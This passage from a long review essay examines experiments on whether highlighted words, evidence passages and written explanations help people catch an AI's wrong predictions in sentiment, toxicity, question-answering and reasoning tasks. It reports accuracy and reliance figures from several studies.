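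- adaptive highlights chosen by a person, one of the researchers, who picked a short, convincing phrase for each label.

The results for beer reviews show where the improvement came from:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the label and confidence | 89% |
| People with the label, confidence and highlights for one label | 88% |

People shown the AI's label and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. Adding highlights lowered performance by one point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Results on book reviews were similar, though the label and confidence helped less, and highlights again made no significant difference (p = 0.22). Highlighting the words for both labels was not significantly better or worse than highlighting them for one.

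A one-point drop is also about what persuasion would produce. People shown the label and confidence were five points more accurate than the AI, so adopting its answer in a fifth of their disagreements would have lowered their accuracy by one point. The drop is small enough to be chance, so its agreement with the formula is only suggestive. The separate results for right and wrong predictions are more informative.

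### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

On beer reviews, highlights for only one label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same effect in an earlier pilot with 150 people and a simpler classifier. The effect in the pilot was weaker when highlights covered both labels, presumably because people saw some evidence against the prediction.

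A small change in average accuracy can hide a large change in accuracy on the reviews the AI got wrong. The AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one point on the first group cancels a loss of more than five points on the second. The average would then show no effect from highlights, even though a moderator using them would catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for one label did about 5 points better than people who saw only the label and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were easy to see, since most people working without the AI got the same reviews right. Participants may have noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI,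 compared with 23% of those who judged beer reviews.

This explanation is incomplete, because people who saw only the label and confidence had the same chance to notice the mistakes. The highlights must also have helped, unless the difference was due to chance, which is possible with only eight reviews. Highlights on unconvincing words may have exposed bad predictions. One participant complained that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and became more cautious as a result. Seventeen participants in the sample described checking the AI's reasoning this way. The exception counts against the claim that highlights always persuade, but it adds only about 0.8 points to overall accuracy, because the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews.

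### Adaptive highlights and highlights chosen by a person

Bansal and colleagues introduced adaptive highlights to reduce people's agreement with the AI where it was most likely to be wrong. They highlighted words for only the predicted label when the AI's confidence was above its median, about 89%, and words for both labels when it was below. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the median and 18 of the 25 below it.

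As intended, people shown this design agreed with uncertain predictions less often than people who always saw highlights for one label. But their accuracy was not significantly higher than with the label and confidence alone, on either beer reviews (p = 0.31) or book reviews (p = 0.28).

The formula for random agreement helps explain why. The AI was right 72% of the time even on the uncertain predictions. If people disagree more often but choose at random which predictions to reject, their accuracy on those reviews falls by 0.44 points for every point that agreement drops. Making readers more suspicious helps only if they can also tell which predictions are likely to be wrong.

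Poor highlights could also have been the problem, since pilot participants had found some of them confusing. The highlights chosen by a person tested this, and they did not significantly change accuracy compared with LIME's adaptive highlights (p = 0.19 for beers and 0.43 for books). People seemed to like them, though. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. The persuasion view predicts this combination of more appealing highlights and no better decisions. However, the researcher chose phrases that seemed convincing, and a phrase can be a convincing reason for a wrong label.

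### The law-school questions

The third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test, which measures logical reasoning. The AI answered 65% of them correctly, and people in a pilot answered 67% correctly. Participants read explanations of one or two sentences instead of seeing highlights, because highlighting words in the question can't show that two statements contradict each other. One of the researchers condensed the book's explanations for the correct answers and wrote supporting arguments for the incorrect ones.

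The explanations did not significantly improve on the label and confidence (p = 0.64), and explaining only the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. This is evidence that written arguments can persuade, but we can infer little from it about highlighted words. The accuracy formula doesn't apply here either, because each question had four options and a person who rejected a wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

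*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* re-analysed the law-school data and questioned the diagnosis of overreliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. A warning that makes people follow the AI less often would therefore not recover most of the lost performance.

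### Replies to the sentiment experiments

Defenders of highlights can reply that the tasks were too easy. Most people can tell whether a beer review is favourable, so they have little to learn from highlighted words. Lai and colleagues expected explanations to help people most on discovering tasks, where the model has found patterns that people don't know, and a failure on beer reviews doesn't refute this.

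The reply is a defence of highlights on tasks like detecting fake reviews, but accepting it means giving up much of the case for them on other tasks. People can judge highlights most easily when they understand the task, so sentiment should have been a favourable test of whether highlights help them catch mistakes. People shown the label and confidence were still wrong on 11% of the beer reviews, so there was also room for improvement.

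A related reply is that showing the AI's confidence is a strong baseline. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the less confident half, so people who saw the confidence already knew roughly where to look. Lai and Tan, by contrast, compared their heatmap with a label alone. Highlights might still be useful in a system that gives no confidence, particularly signed highlights, which convey some of the same information.

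But a designer who can show a reliable percentage would need some other reason to add highlights. Reliable percentages take work to produce, since RoBERTa's raw confidence scores were poor, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct them using separate data before showing them to anyone.

A null average can also result from offsetting effects. Highlights may help some readers and mislead others, or help on some reviews and hurt on others, as the beer results suggest. This possibility is a reason to look for better designs, and it motivated adaptive highlights. But it doesn't justify using the highlights that Bansal and colleagues tested, because someone choosing one display for all users gets the average effect. The experiment was also large enough to detect a useful gain on beer reviews. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread puts the effect of highlights for one label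 between a loss of about 2.5 points and a gain of about half a point.

Highlights might save time as well as improve accuracy. Among participants who mentioned using them, 27% in the beer experiment and 32% in the book experiment used them to read faster, though Bansal and colleagues did not set out to measure speed. Faster reading would help a moderator with thousands of posts, but someone who skims from one highlight to the next can easily miss the sentence that contradicts the label.

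Participants may also have had too little reason to check the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without scrutiny, and four that did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. The survey covers many kinds of explanation, and its comparison does not separate expertise from motivation. Bansal and colleagues addressed motivation by paying a bonus only to people who outperformed the AI, but they accept that their results may not apply to experts making serious decisions.

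The wider evidence is mixed but not encouraging. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations based on the importance of each input, such as highlights, rarely lead to complementary performance or help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues listed five earlier studies of such explanations for single predictions, not all of them about text. Two found a harmful effect on reliance, two found a helpful effect, and one found no effect.

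### Hotel reviews with an AI that is right half the time

Schemmer and colleagues ran a two-step experiment comparing people who saw only the AI's label with people who also saw LIME highlights. The AI was right on only eight of the 16 hotel reviews they chose, so persuading people to agree with it could not help.

The first results suggested that highlights might lead people to accept wrong AI labels. *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) reports a pre-test with 41 people. When the AI wrongly labelled a review as fake, people gave up a correct answer of "genuine" in 10% of cases without highlights and in 21% with them. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and highlights made almost no difference when the AI wrongly labelled a review as genuine.

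The main experiment, with 200 participants, did not confirm the warning:

| | Label alone | Label and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final answers correct | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Highlights made people more willing to accept correct advice (p = 0.05) without significantly weakening their resistance to wrong advice (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were therefore not simply following the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR. They suggest that the highlights taught people something about the task, and that people in this situation may be learning from the AI more than judging it. A footnote adds that the fall in RSR from their pre-test was not significant in the larger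 sample.

Highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, which means they reduced people's refusals to switch by about 13%. If they had reduced refusals by the same share when the advice was wrong, RSR would have dropped from 71.9% to about 62%. It dropped only to 69.5%, which favours the view that highlights inform. But the reported test leaves a margin of roughly 8 points either way, so the larger drop is only just compatible with the data, and the experiment doesn't rule out persuasion.

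The change in accuracy is better evidence for highlights. An AI that is right half the time can't make people more accurate just by persuading them. People with highlights improved by 2.4 points between their first and final answers, while people with the label alone got worse by 1.6 points. This difference was significant (p = 0.02), but part of it arose because the group with highlights happened to start lower. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither group achieved complementary performance.

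Highlights also did not make people trust the AI more. Average trust was 4.4 on a seven-point scale with highlights and 4.45 without. People who trusted the AI more did accept more advice of both kinds, which is consistent with the persuasion view, but highlights did not account for their higher trust. If highlights persuade people, they probably do so one prediction at a time and not by raising general trust in the AI.

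Schemmer and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict the beer-review result, because their experiment differed in three ways that favour highlights. Its hotel reviews were hard enough for people to learn something from the highlights, and its comparison group saw no confidence score. People also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them harder to persuade. The experiment suggests that highlights can inform people, but it doesn't show that they would in an ordinary display.

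### Written explanations from newer systems

Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested explanations in sentences rather than highlighted words, and several found the same pattern as Bansal and colleagues. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations written by language models. As *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

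In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised a combined measure of accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, they did not increase agreement significantly more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When an AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often is enough to raise the score.

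The 2025 experiment also found that people relied less on incorrect answers when the system cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people's reported reliance on the AI rose with how often they used its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and fell with how often they used the underlying evidence. Because these are correlations, we can't tell whether using the evidence made people cautious or whether people who were already cautious used it more.

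## The case that highlights help when readers can check the answer: question answering and reading comprehension

Supporters of the third view argue that most experiments tested highlights on tasks where they were unlikely to help. In a beer review, a highlighted "delicious" can't establish that the review is positive, because the reviewer may criticize the taste in the next sentence. In question answering, one sentence can be enough to check the answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and receives the answer "Ulm" with a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace, they can accept the answer without reading further.

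The Einstein example comes from *In Search of Verifiability*, in which Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached that answer. Even accurate highlights of the words that influenced a classifier are therefore usually poor decision aids.

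### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI's answer is that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but following a drawn line takes seconds. People can accept the answer if the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and solve the maze themselves if it doesn't.

This gives people a way to benefit from an AI that is worse than they are. Suppose they can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and answer the question themselves whenever it is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy and h is their own accuracy on the questions it gets wrong, then:

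accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. If people could check its answers, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. Their accuracy would instead fall towards the AI's 10% if they were persuaded to accept its answers without checking.

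Few real tasks come close to this ideal. The reader has to trust the source and know enough to recognise a correct answer. The text also has to determine the answer, which it can't do if the question is whether a defendant will commit another crime. Even then, the reader may be able to confirm a right answer but not rule out a wrong one. A drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and a passage that fails to support an answer doesn't prove the answer wrong. Comparisons are even harder to check, because to show which of three exits is nearest, the AI would have to draw the shortest path to each.

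Highlights on a classified text rarely meet these conditions. A reader may accept a wrong label because the highlighted words seem a believable reason for it, or reject a correct label because they seem a silly one. Even a reader who avoids both mistakes has to read the whole text, so the highlights save no time.

Fok and Weld tested their claim against 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in five of them let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with AI help did better than either the AI or people alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than both when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

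The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. Some of their decisions were close. For multiple-choice questions about long documents, they counted fixed explanations as uncheckable and interactive ones as checkable. Of the five successes, one used mazes and two used interactive explanations. The other two experiments gave people passages of text as evidence for an answer, one for quiz questions and the other for questions from a search engine.

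### Influence, evidence and uncertainty

Highlights in question answering can mean three different things, although they may look identical on screen:

- Influence highlights mark words that affected the model's answer. They are the kind that LIME and attention weights produce.
- Evidence highlights mark a passage that is supposed to support the answer. The reader can compare the passage with the answer.
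- Uncertainty highlights mark words in the answer itself that the model gave a low probability. They suggest where to look for a mistake but provide nothing to check it against.

A question about American baseball shows how influence, evidence and uncertainty highlights can differ. A system is asked how many teams play in the National League and answers "30". According to its source, 30 teams play in the National League and American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Influence highlights might fall on "30 teams" and "National League", which match the question and make the wrong answer look right. An evidence highlight on "15 teams in each league" would expose the mistake. An uncertainty highlight would colour the "30" in the answer if the model's confidence in it were low.

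The words a model relies on may also be the words that support its answer. Even then, separate highlighted words may not show how the evidence fits together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking system that highlights "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The highlights don't show that "Rodney" in the claim corresponds to "Rodney" in the evidence, so some newer methods highlight matching pairs of words or phrases.

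### Quiz questions for experts and novices

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) tested influence highlights and evidence passages in Quizbowl, a trivia game. Players see each question one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and may interrupt when they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so players need to be fast and accurate.

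The AI searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the document most similar to the question, and used that document's label as its answer. Players could receive three kinds of help, alone or in any combination:

- the AI's top ten guesses, with a score for each;
- short passages from the documents that led to its top guess;
- highlights on the words in the question that had matched those documents.

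When a player saw both passages and highlights, the matching words were highlighted in the question and the passages. The combination of aids changed from question to question, which let the researchers separate its effect from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. After exclusions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 Mechanical Turk workers.

Highlights and passages both made players more accurate. Highlights were the most useful single aid for the experts, who gained still more when they also saw the passages. Novices benefited most from the passages and gained nothing extra from seeing both, perhaps because they had too much to read in too little time.

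Both groups also answered earlier, and highlights had the largest effect on speed. On a question about Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience", three experts saw a passage about his refusal to pay a poll tax, and all three answered correctly before they were halfway through the question. The earliest correct answer from an expert who didn't see the passage came 72% of the way through.

With the AI's help, novices interrupted about as early as experts did but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much and could not tell good suggestions from misleading ones as well as experts could. Experts sometimes trusted it too little. Three of them rejected the correct answer "Copernicus" even though the passage supported it, possibly because its wording was confusing.

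The gains in accuracy may not have come from checking the AI's answers. The AI was good enough to beat top players, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. The panel of passages also named the AI's top guess, so some of the benefit credited to the passages may have come from seeing the answer. The experts' gain from highlights alone is harder to explain this way, because highlights on the question did not reveal the AI's answer. Those highlights could have drawn attention to the most useful clues, which would support the view that highlights inform readers.

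### Search questions by voice and on screen

In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with questions that people had typed into Google. A neural system from 2020 found passages in Wikipedia and extracted a short answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right on half of them, which removed the advantage of simply agreeing with it.

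They hired 75 Mechanical Turk workers for each of seven displays. Each worker accepted or rejected the answers to 40 questions, gaining 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Five of the displays used a synthetic voice and two used a screen. Every display except the plain answer also gave the system's confidence, which the researchers had corrected to make it more reliable.

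| What the workers received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Voice: answer only | 57.2% |
| Voice: answer and confidence | 68.1% |
| Voice: answer, confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% |
| Voice: answer, confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% |
| Voice: answer, confidence and a summary written by the researchers | 71.3% |
| Screen: answer, confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 74.7% |
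| Screen: answer, confidence and the whole passage | 77.6% |

When people heard the answers by voice, adding a single sentence of evidence improved their performance by 7.5 points over the answer and confidence alone. Highlights had not improved on that baseline in the beer-review experiment. The whole passage took 30 to 40 seconds to hear and brought no significant gain. The written summary was as short as the sentence and contained more information, but it worked less well, probably because listeners found it harder to follow.

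The separate results for right and wrong answers are the best evidence for the third view. People accepted 40% of the wrong answers when they heard only the answer and confidence, and 34% when they also heard the sentence. The overall accuracy figures imply that acceptance of correct answers rose from about 76% to 85%. Persuasion would have raised both rates, so the sentence must have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

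The results on screen look even better, since people who read the whole passage accepted only 30% of the wrong answers. But González and colleagues compared the screen displays with the voice baseline and had no group that saw just the answer and confidence on screen, so part of the improvement may have come from reading instead of listening.

The researchers also removed questions on which the system was right but its passage didn't justify the answer. A real system would sometimes produce such passages, and people might then reject correct answers. Participants also didn't have to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Fok and Weld count the experiment as a case of complementary performance, but 77.6% accuracy at spotting mistakes is not directly comparable with the system's 50% accuracy at answering questions.

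Evidence could still mislead people. About 30% of the questions fooled them repeatedly. In most of these, the passage made the answer plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and gave a sentence describing him as a Catholic priest and friar. Many people accepted the answer, although nothing in the sentence was about adoption. Most of the other cases involved words shared by the question and the passage, as in the baseball example.

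These displays all gave people a piece of text they would not otherwise have had, but none coloured any words. About 40% of the people who commented on the on-screen passage said that highlighting its key parts would make checking easier and faster. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that it would also make checking more accurate.

### Highlights on a passage people already have

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave all their participants the source text, which was 125 to 175 words long. The questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a phrase in the accompanying text. BERT answered the questions, and the researchers chose them so that half of BERT's answers were wrong.

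Some participants saw influence highlights from one of two methods. The first, integrated gradients, scores each word by adding up how strongly the output responds to it as the input changes from a blank text to the real one. The second passes the output's score back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the words. Another group saw highlights from people the researchers had asked to mark the text that explained their answers. Human and machine highlights overlapped by only 21%. The remaining groups saw written explanations or no explanation.

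In one example, the question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights included "posthumously declared", which appears just before that phrase in the passage. The correct title, Khagan, appears earlier in the same sentence. A reader who looks first at the highlighted words will find apparent support for the wrong answer and may miss the right one.

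Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People who saw no explanation scored somewhat higher than those who saw human highlights or ChatGPT's explanations. People who saw integrated gradients scored highest, although that display received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality and trust. The experiment had 136 participants across seven displays, about 19 each, so it could have missed moderate effects, and its ranking of the displays may be due to chance.

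Pafla and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to score lower. They warn that a helpful-looking explanation can do harm when it supports a wrong answer. The correlation could also arise because people who spot many of the AI's mistakes have good reason to stop trusting it.

Readers may benefit from having access to the evidence, which would explain the difference from the search-question experiment. González's participants couldn't check an answer without the supporting sentence, whereas Pafla's could check every answer by reading a short paragraph. Highlights could still save time by helping readers find the right line, as they might in a long contract or medical record. But highlighting the words that influenced the model may lead readers to the wrong line, and highlights can save little time in a 150-word text.

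### Supporting facts in answers from language models

Language models can mark the evidence for their own answers. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) proposed Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model first repeats the question and puts tags around the important facts. It then writes out its reasoning, with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so the reader can trace a number in the answer back to the same number in the question.

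The researchers tested the effect on 63 university students. They took 120 answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions from 2024 models such as Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Half of the answers were correct. Two groups of students saw the same answers with the full question and reasoning, but only one group saw coloured highlights. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each.

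| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights saved time but made people much more willing to accept wrong answers. People accepted correct answers 5.7 percentage points more often and wrong answers 17.4 points more often. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this works out to a drop in overall accuracy from 75.5% to 69.7%.

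One of the wrong answers that people accepted shows how this can happen. The question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of a football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". The answer matched the highlights, so readers who checked only those would have missed the mistake. They needed to read the rest of the passage, because highlights can confirm that a fact appears in the text but not that the model found every relevant fact.

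In another case, the model highlighted the right facts and then skipped a subtraction. Evidence highlights don't help with this kind of mistake, because every number in the answer comes from the question.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, since models are right far more than half the time. They combined their results with the models' scores on 17 datasets and estimated an average gain of 3.3 points. By their figures, highlights help when the model is right more than about 75% of the time, but the gain comes entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly about 81.5% of the time with highlights and 78% without, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer without reading it.

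The estimate also depends on the 5.7-point difference for correct answers, which may be chance. A rough calculation from the spread of the students' scores, assuming two groups of about equal size, puts its standard error at around 6 points. The 17.4-point difference for wrong answers has a standard error of around 7 points, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

However, some of the harm may come from the scoring. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the decision as a rejection. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, and each timeout on a wrong answer counted as catching the mistake.

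Asking the models for highlight tags also raised their accuracy by about 2.6 points on arithmetic and on question answering, perhaps because it made them use more of the facts in the question. This gain could offset some of the harm, but probably not all of it. Suppose a model is wrong 12.6% of the time without tags and 10% of the time with them. At the acceptance rates in the experiment, people would accept a wrong answer on 3.5% of questions without highlights and 4.5% with them.

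*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that checks a chatbot's answers about data more directly, by comparing each claim with the underlying data. It highlights the supporting data in blue if the claim is correct and the inconsistency in red if it is not. For correct claims, people tended to rate the answer as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. Persuasion could also produce this increase in agreement with correct claims. The red highlights are more promising because they draw attention to evidence against the answer, which the football highlights left out.

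In the wider research on chatbots, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. If so, the colours in Highlighted Chain of Thought may have worked more like an explanation than a source, because the students already had the facts and the colours made the answer look well supported.

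The same review points out that most studies record only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. If people rely less on wrong answers, they may have checked them successfully or just become more suspicious. Recording which sources people open and how long they spend on them would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Words the model is unsure of

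Uncertainty highlights are meant to make people more cautious. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used these probabilities to colour advice from GPT-4o. They marked a token in red if the logarithm of its probability was below −1 (a probability under about 37%) and in pink if it was between −1 and −0.5 (about 37% to 61%).

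A low probability doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is doubtful, because the probability may be split between two words with the same meaning. A mistake that the model gave a high probability will have no colour. The participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had calculated the uncertainty.

The experiment had 400 participants in four groups. One group received ordinary advice and another received the same kind of advice with uncertainty highlights. A third saw a standing reminder to verify the information, and a fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it. Everyone answered two difficult law-school admission questions, received advice that was right half the time, and then answered again. The researchers looked at cases in which the first answer differed from the advice:

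| | Ordinary advice | Uncertainty highlights | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 38% | 44% |

With uncertainty highlights, people followed wrong advice significantly less often (p = 0.01). They also followed correct advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The gap between the two rates grew only from 10 points to 14, so the highlights lowered agreement overall and did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Final accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with ordinary advice. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it.

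The highlights had other drawbacks. People spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. Their confidence also rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. In a second task, people estimated the number of beans in a jar from a photograph. Uncertainty highlights made them less likely to adopt the AI's number outright but did not improve their estimates.

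The reminder did better on the law-school questions and added almost no time. It was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following correct and wrong advice (p = 0.04). It was identical for every question, so people can't have learned from it which advice to doubt. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of going along with the AI. It did not help with the jars, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring a reminder they see every day. There were only two law-school questions, so the result may depend on those particular questions.

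## Whether highlights help people catch wrong classifications

The three views differ most over texts that the AI gets wrong. If highlights inform readers, people who see them should reject more wrong labels, whereas if highlights persuade, people should accept more of them. If highlights help only where readers can check them, the result should depend on the kind of mistake. When a classifier labels a comment toxic because of one harmless word, the reader can look at the highlighted word and disagree, but when it overlooks an insult, there is no highlight to check.

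Bansal and colleagues found that people shown highlights caught fewer of the AI's mistakes on beer reviews and more on book reviews, but each set of reviews contained only eight mistakes.

### Why a fair test needs many mistakes

A classifier that is right 87% of the time makes two or three mistakes on 20 reviews, which is too few to measure how well a participant catches them. A participant can also raise their accuracy on such a sample just by agreeing with the classifier more often.

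In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) avoided both problems by choosing texts that their model often got wrong, where people can't become more accurate just by agreeing with the model more often. They argue that an explanation is useful only if people reject the model's wrong classifications more often than its correct ones.

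### Toxic comments and a model that was usually wrong

The texts were comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, taken from a public dataset in which at least ten people had rated each one. Because toxicity is subjective, participants had to predict what share of raters found a comment toxic, which has a correct answer. The options were under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75%.

The model was a recurrent neural network, a type that newer language models have replaced. As in Lei and colleagues' work on extracted rationales, it selected some of the words and predicted the answer from those alone. An extra part of the training pushed it to select every toxic phrase, so that it would rate the remaining words as harmless. It usually selected nothing in comments it rated as low in toxicity.

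This model picked the right class 86% of the time on an ordinary sample, but Carton and colleagues chose 96 comments, 24 from each class, on which it was right exactly half the time. Some of its apparent mistakes might have been errors in the old ratings, so they collected new ratings from 54 people per comment. The model was right on only 37.5% of the comments according to the new ratings.

Another 480 Mechanical Turk workers then judged 48 comments each and earned 5 cents for every correct answer. The instructions warned them that the model was "not entirely reliable". Each worker saw one of six displays, with 80 workers per display. Two displays used simpler highlights, one marking only the most toxic passage and the other marking single words that a separate word-counting classifier associated with toxicity.

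| Display | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high | Agreed with model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction, no highlights | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and most toxic passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
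| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |
| Model alone | 37.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% | | |

The paper calls errors false negatives or false positives. In every row, these and the correct answers add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so false negatives are all the answers that put a comment in too low a class, and false positives are all those that put it in too high a class. For example, rating a very toxic comment as fairly toxic counts as a false negative.

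No display changed accuracy significantly. Adding full highlights to the prediction left accuracy and agreement almost unchanged. This counts against the view that highlights inform people, and it does not support the view that they persuade people to agree more overall.

The prediction raised people's agreement with the model by 10.3 points, which means they gave up about 18% of their disagreements with it. Their accuracy fell by 1.9 points. It would have fallen by about 3 points if they had given up the same share at random. Carton and colleagues conclude that people were as likely to discard good advice as bad.

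The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller one. Highlights may also have been poorly suited to the task. Carton and colleagues suggest that people had little trouble finding the offensive words but struggled to guess how many others would object to them. Highlights can't show whether 49% or 51% of raters found a comment toxic, but that difference changes the comment's class.

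The keyword highlights ignored context but did about as well as the full ones. Carton and colleagues take this to mean that a simple word list may be good enough for marking text. But the comparison was weak, because the model rated about half of the comments as non-toxic and none of the methods marked much in those.

### What readers miss when nothing is marked

Showing highlights without a prediction raised the share of comments that people rated too low from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004) and lowered the share they rated too high from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.03).

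Carton and colleagues think readers concentrated on the marked text and overlooked toxic passages elsewhere. A reader who sees a red word can consider it in context and may decide that it is a joke or a quotation, which prevents a false alarm. But when a comment has no red words, a reader may assume it is harmless and skim past an insult that the model missed.

The results when people saw a prediction fit this explanation. Highlights made people agree less often with predictions that a comment was toxic and more often with predictions that it was not. These changes offset each other, so overall agreement stayed the same. The third view of highlights accounts for this best, since readers can check a marked word but have nothing to check when no words are marked.

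Highlights might instead have made everything look milder, for example because one red phrase in a long comment seems minor. The display that marked only the most toxic passage left more toxic text unmarked than the full highlights did, and people using it rated slightly more comments too low (35.7% against 33.7%). This fits the first explanation, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). A better test would compare mistakes on comments where the model marked all the toxic text with mistakes on comments where it missed some.

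Fewer false alarms might suit a site that mainly wants to avoid deleting innocent posts, but a site more concerned about leaving abuse online would be worse off.

Highlights also saved time, but only compared with showing the prediction alone. The prediction slowed people down from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights brought the time back to 10.0 seconds, almost the same as showing the comment by itself. Carton and colleagues suggest that where time doesn't matter, it may be better to leave highlights out, so that people have to think through their disagreements with the model.

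### How highlights changed the reading of medical abstracts

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) interviewed 30 people, most without a background in biomedicine, for *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*. Participants decided whether abstracts of medical articles belonged to a topic that a classifier had predicted, such as "mortality" in research on COVID-19. Half of the predictions were wrong. Each participant saw only the predicted topic for 12 abstracts, and also saw the classifier's confidence and highlighted sentences for another 12. A sentence was shaded darker if the classifier was more confident of the topic when given that sentence alone.

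| | Topic only | With confidence and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Accepted correct topics | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Accepted wrong topics | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Time per abstract | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
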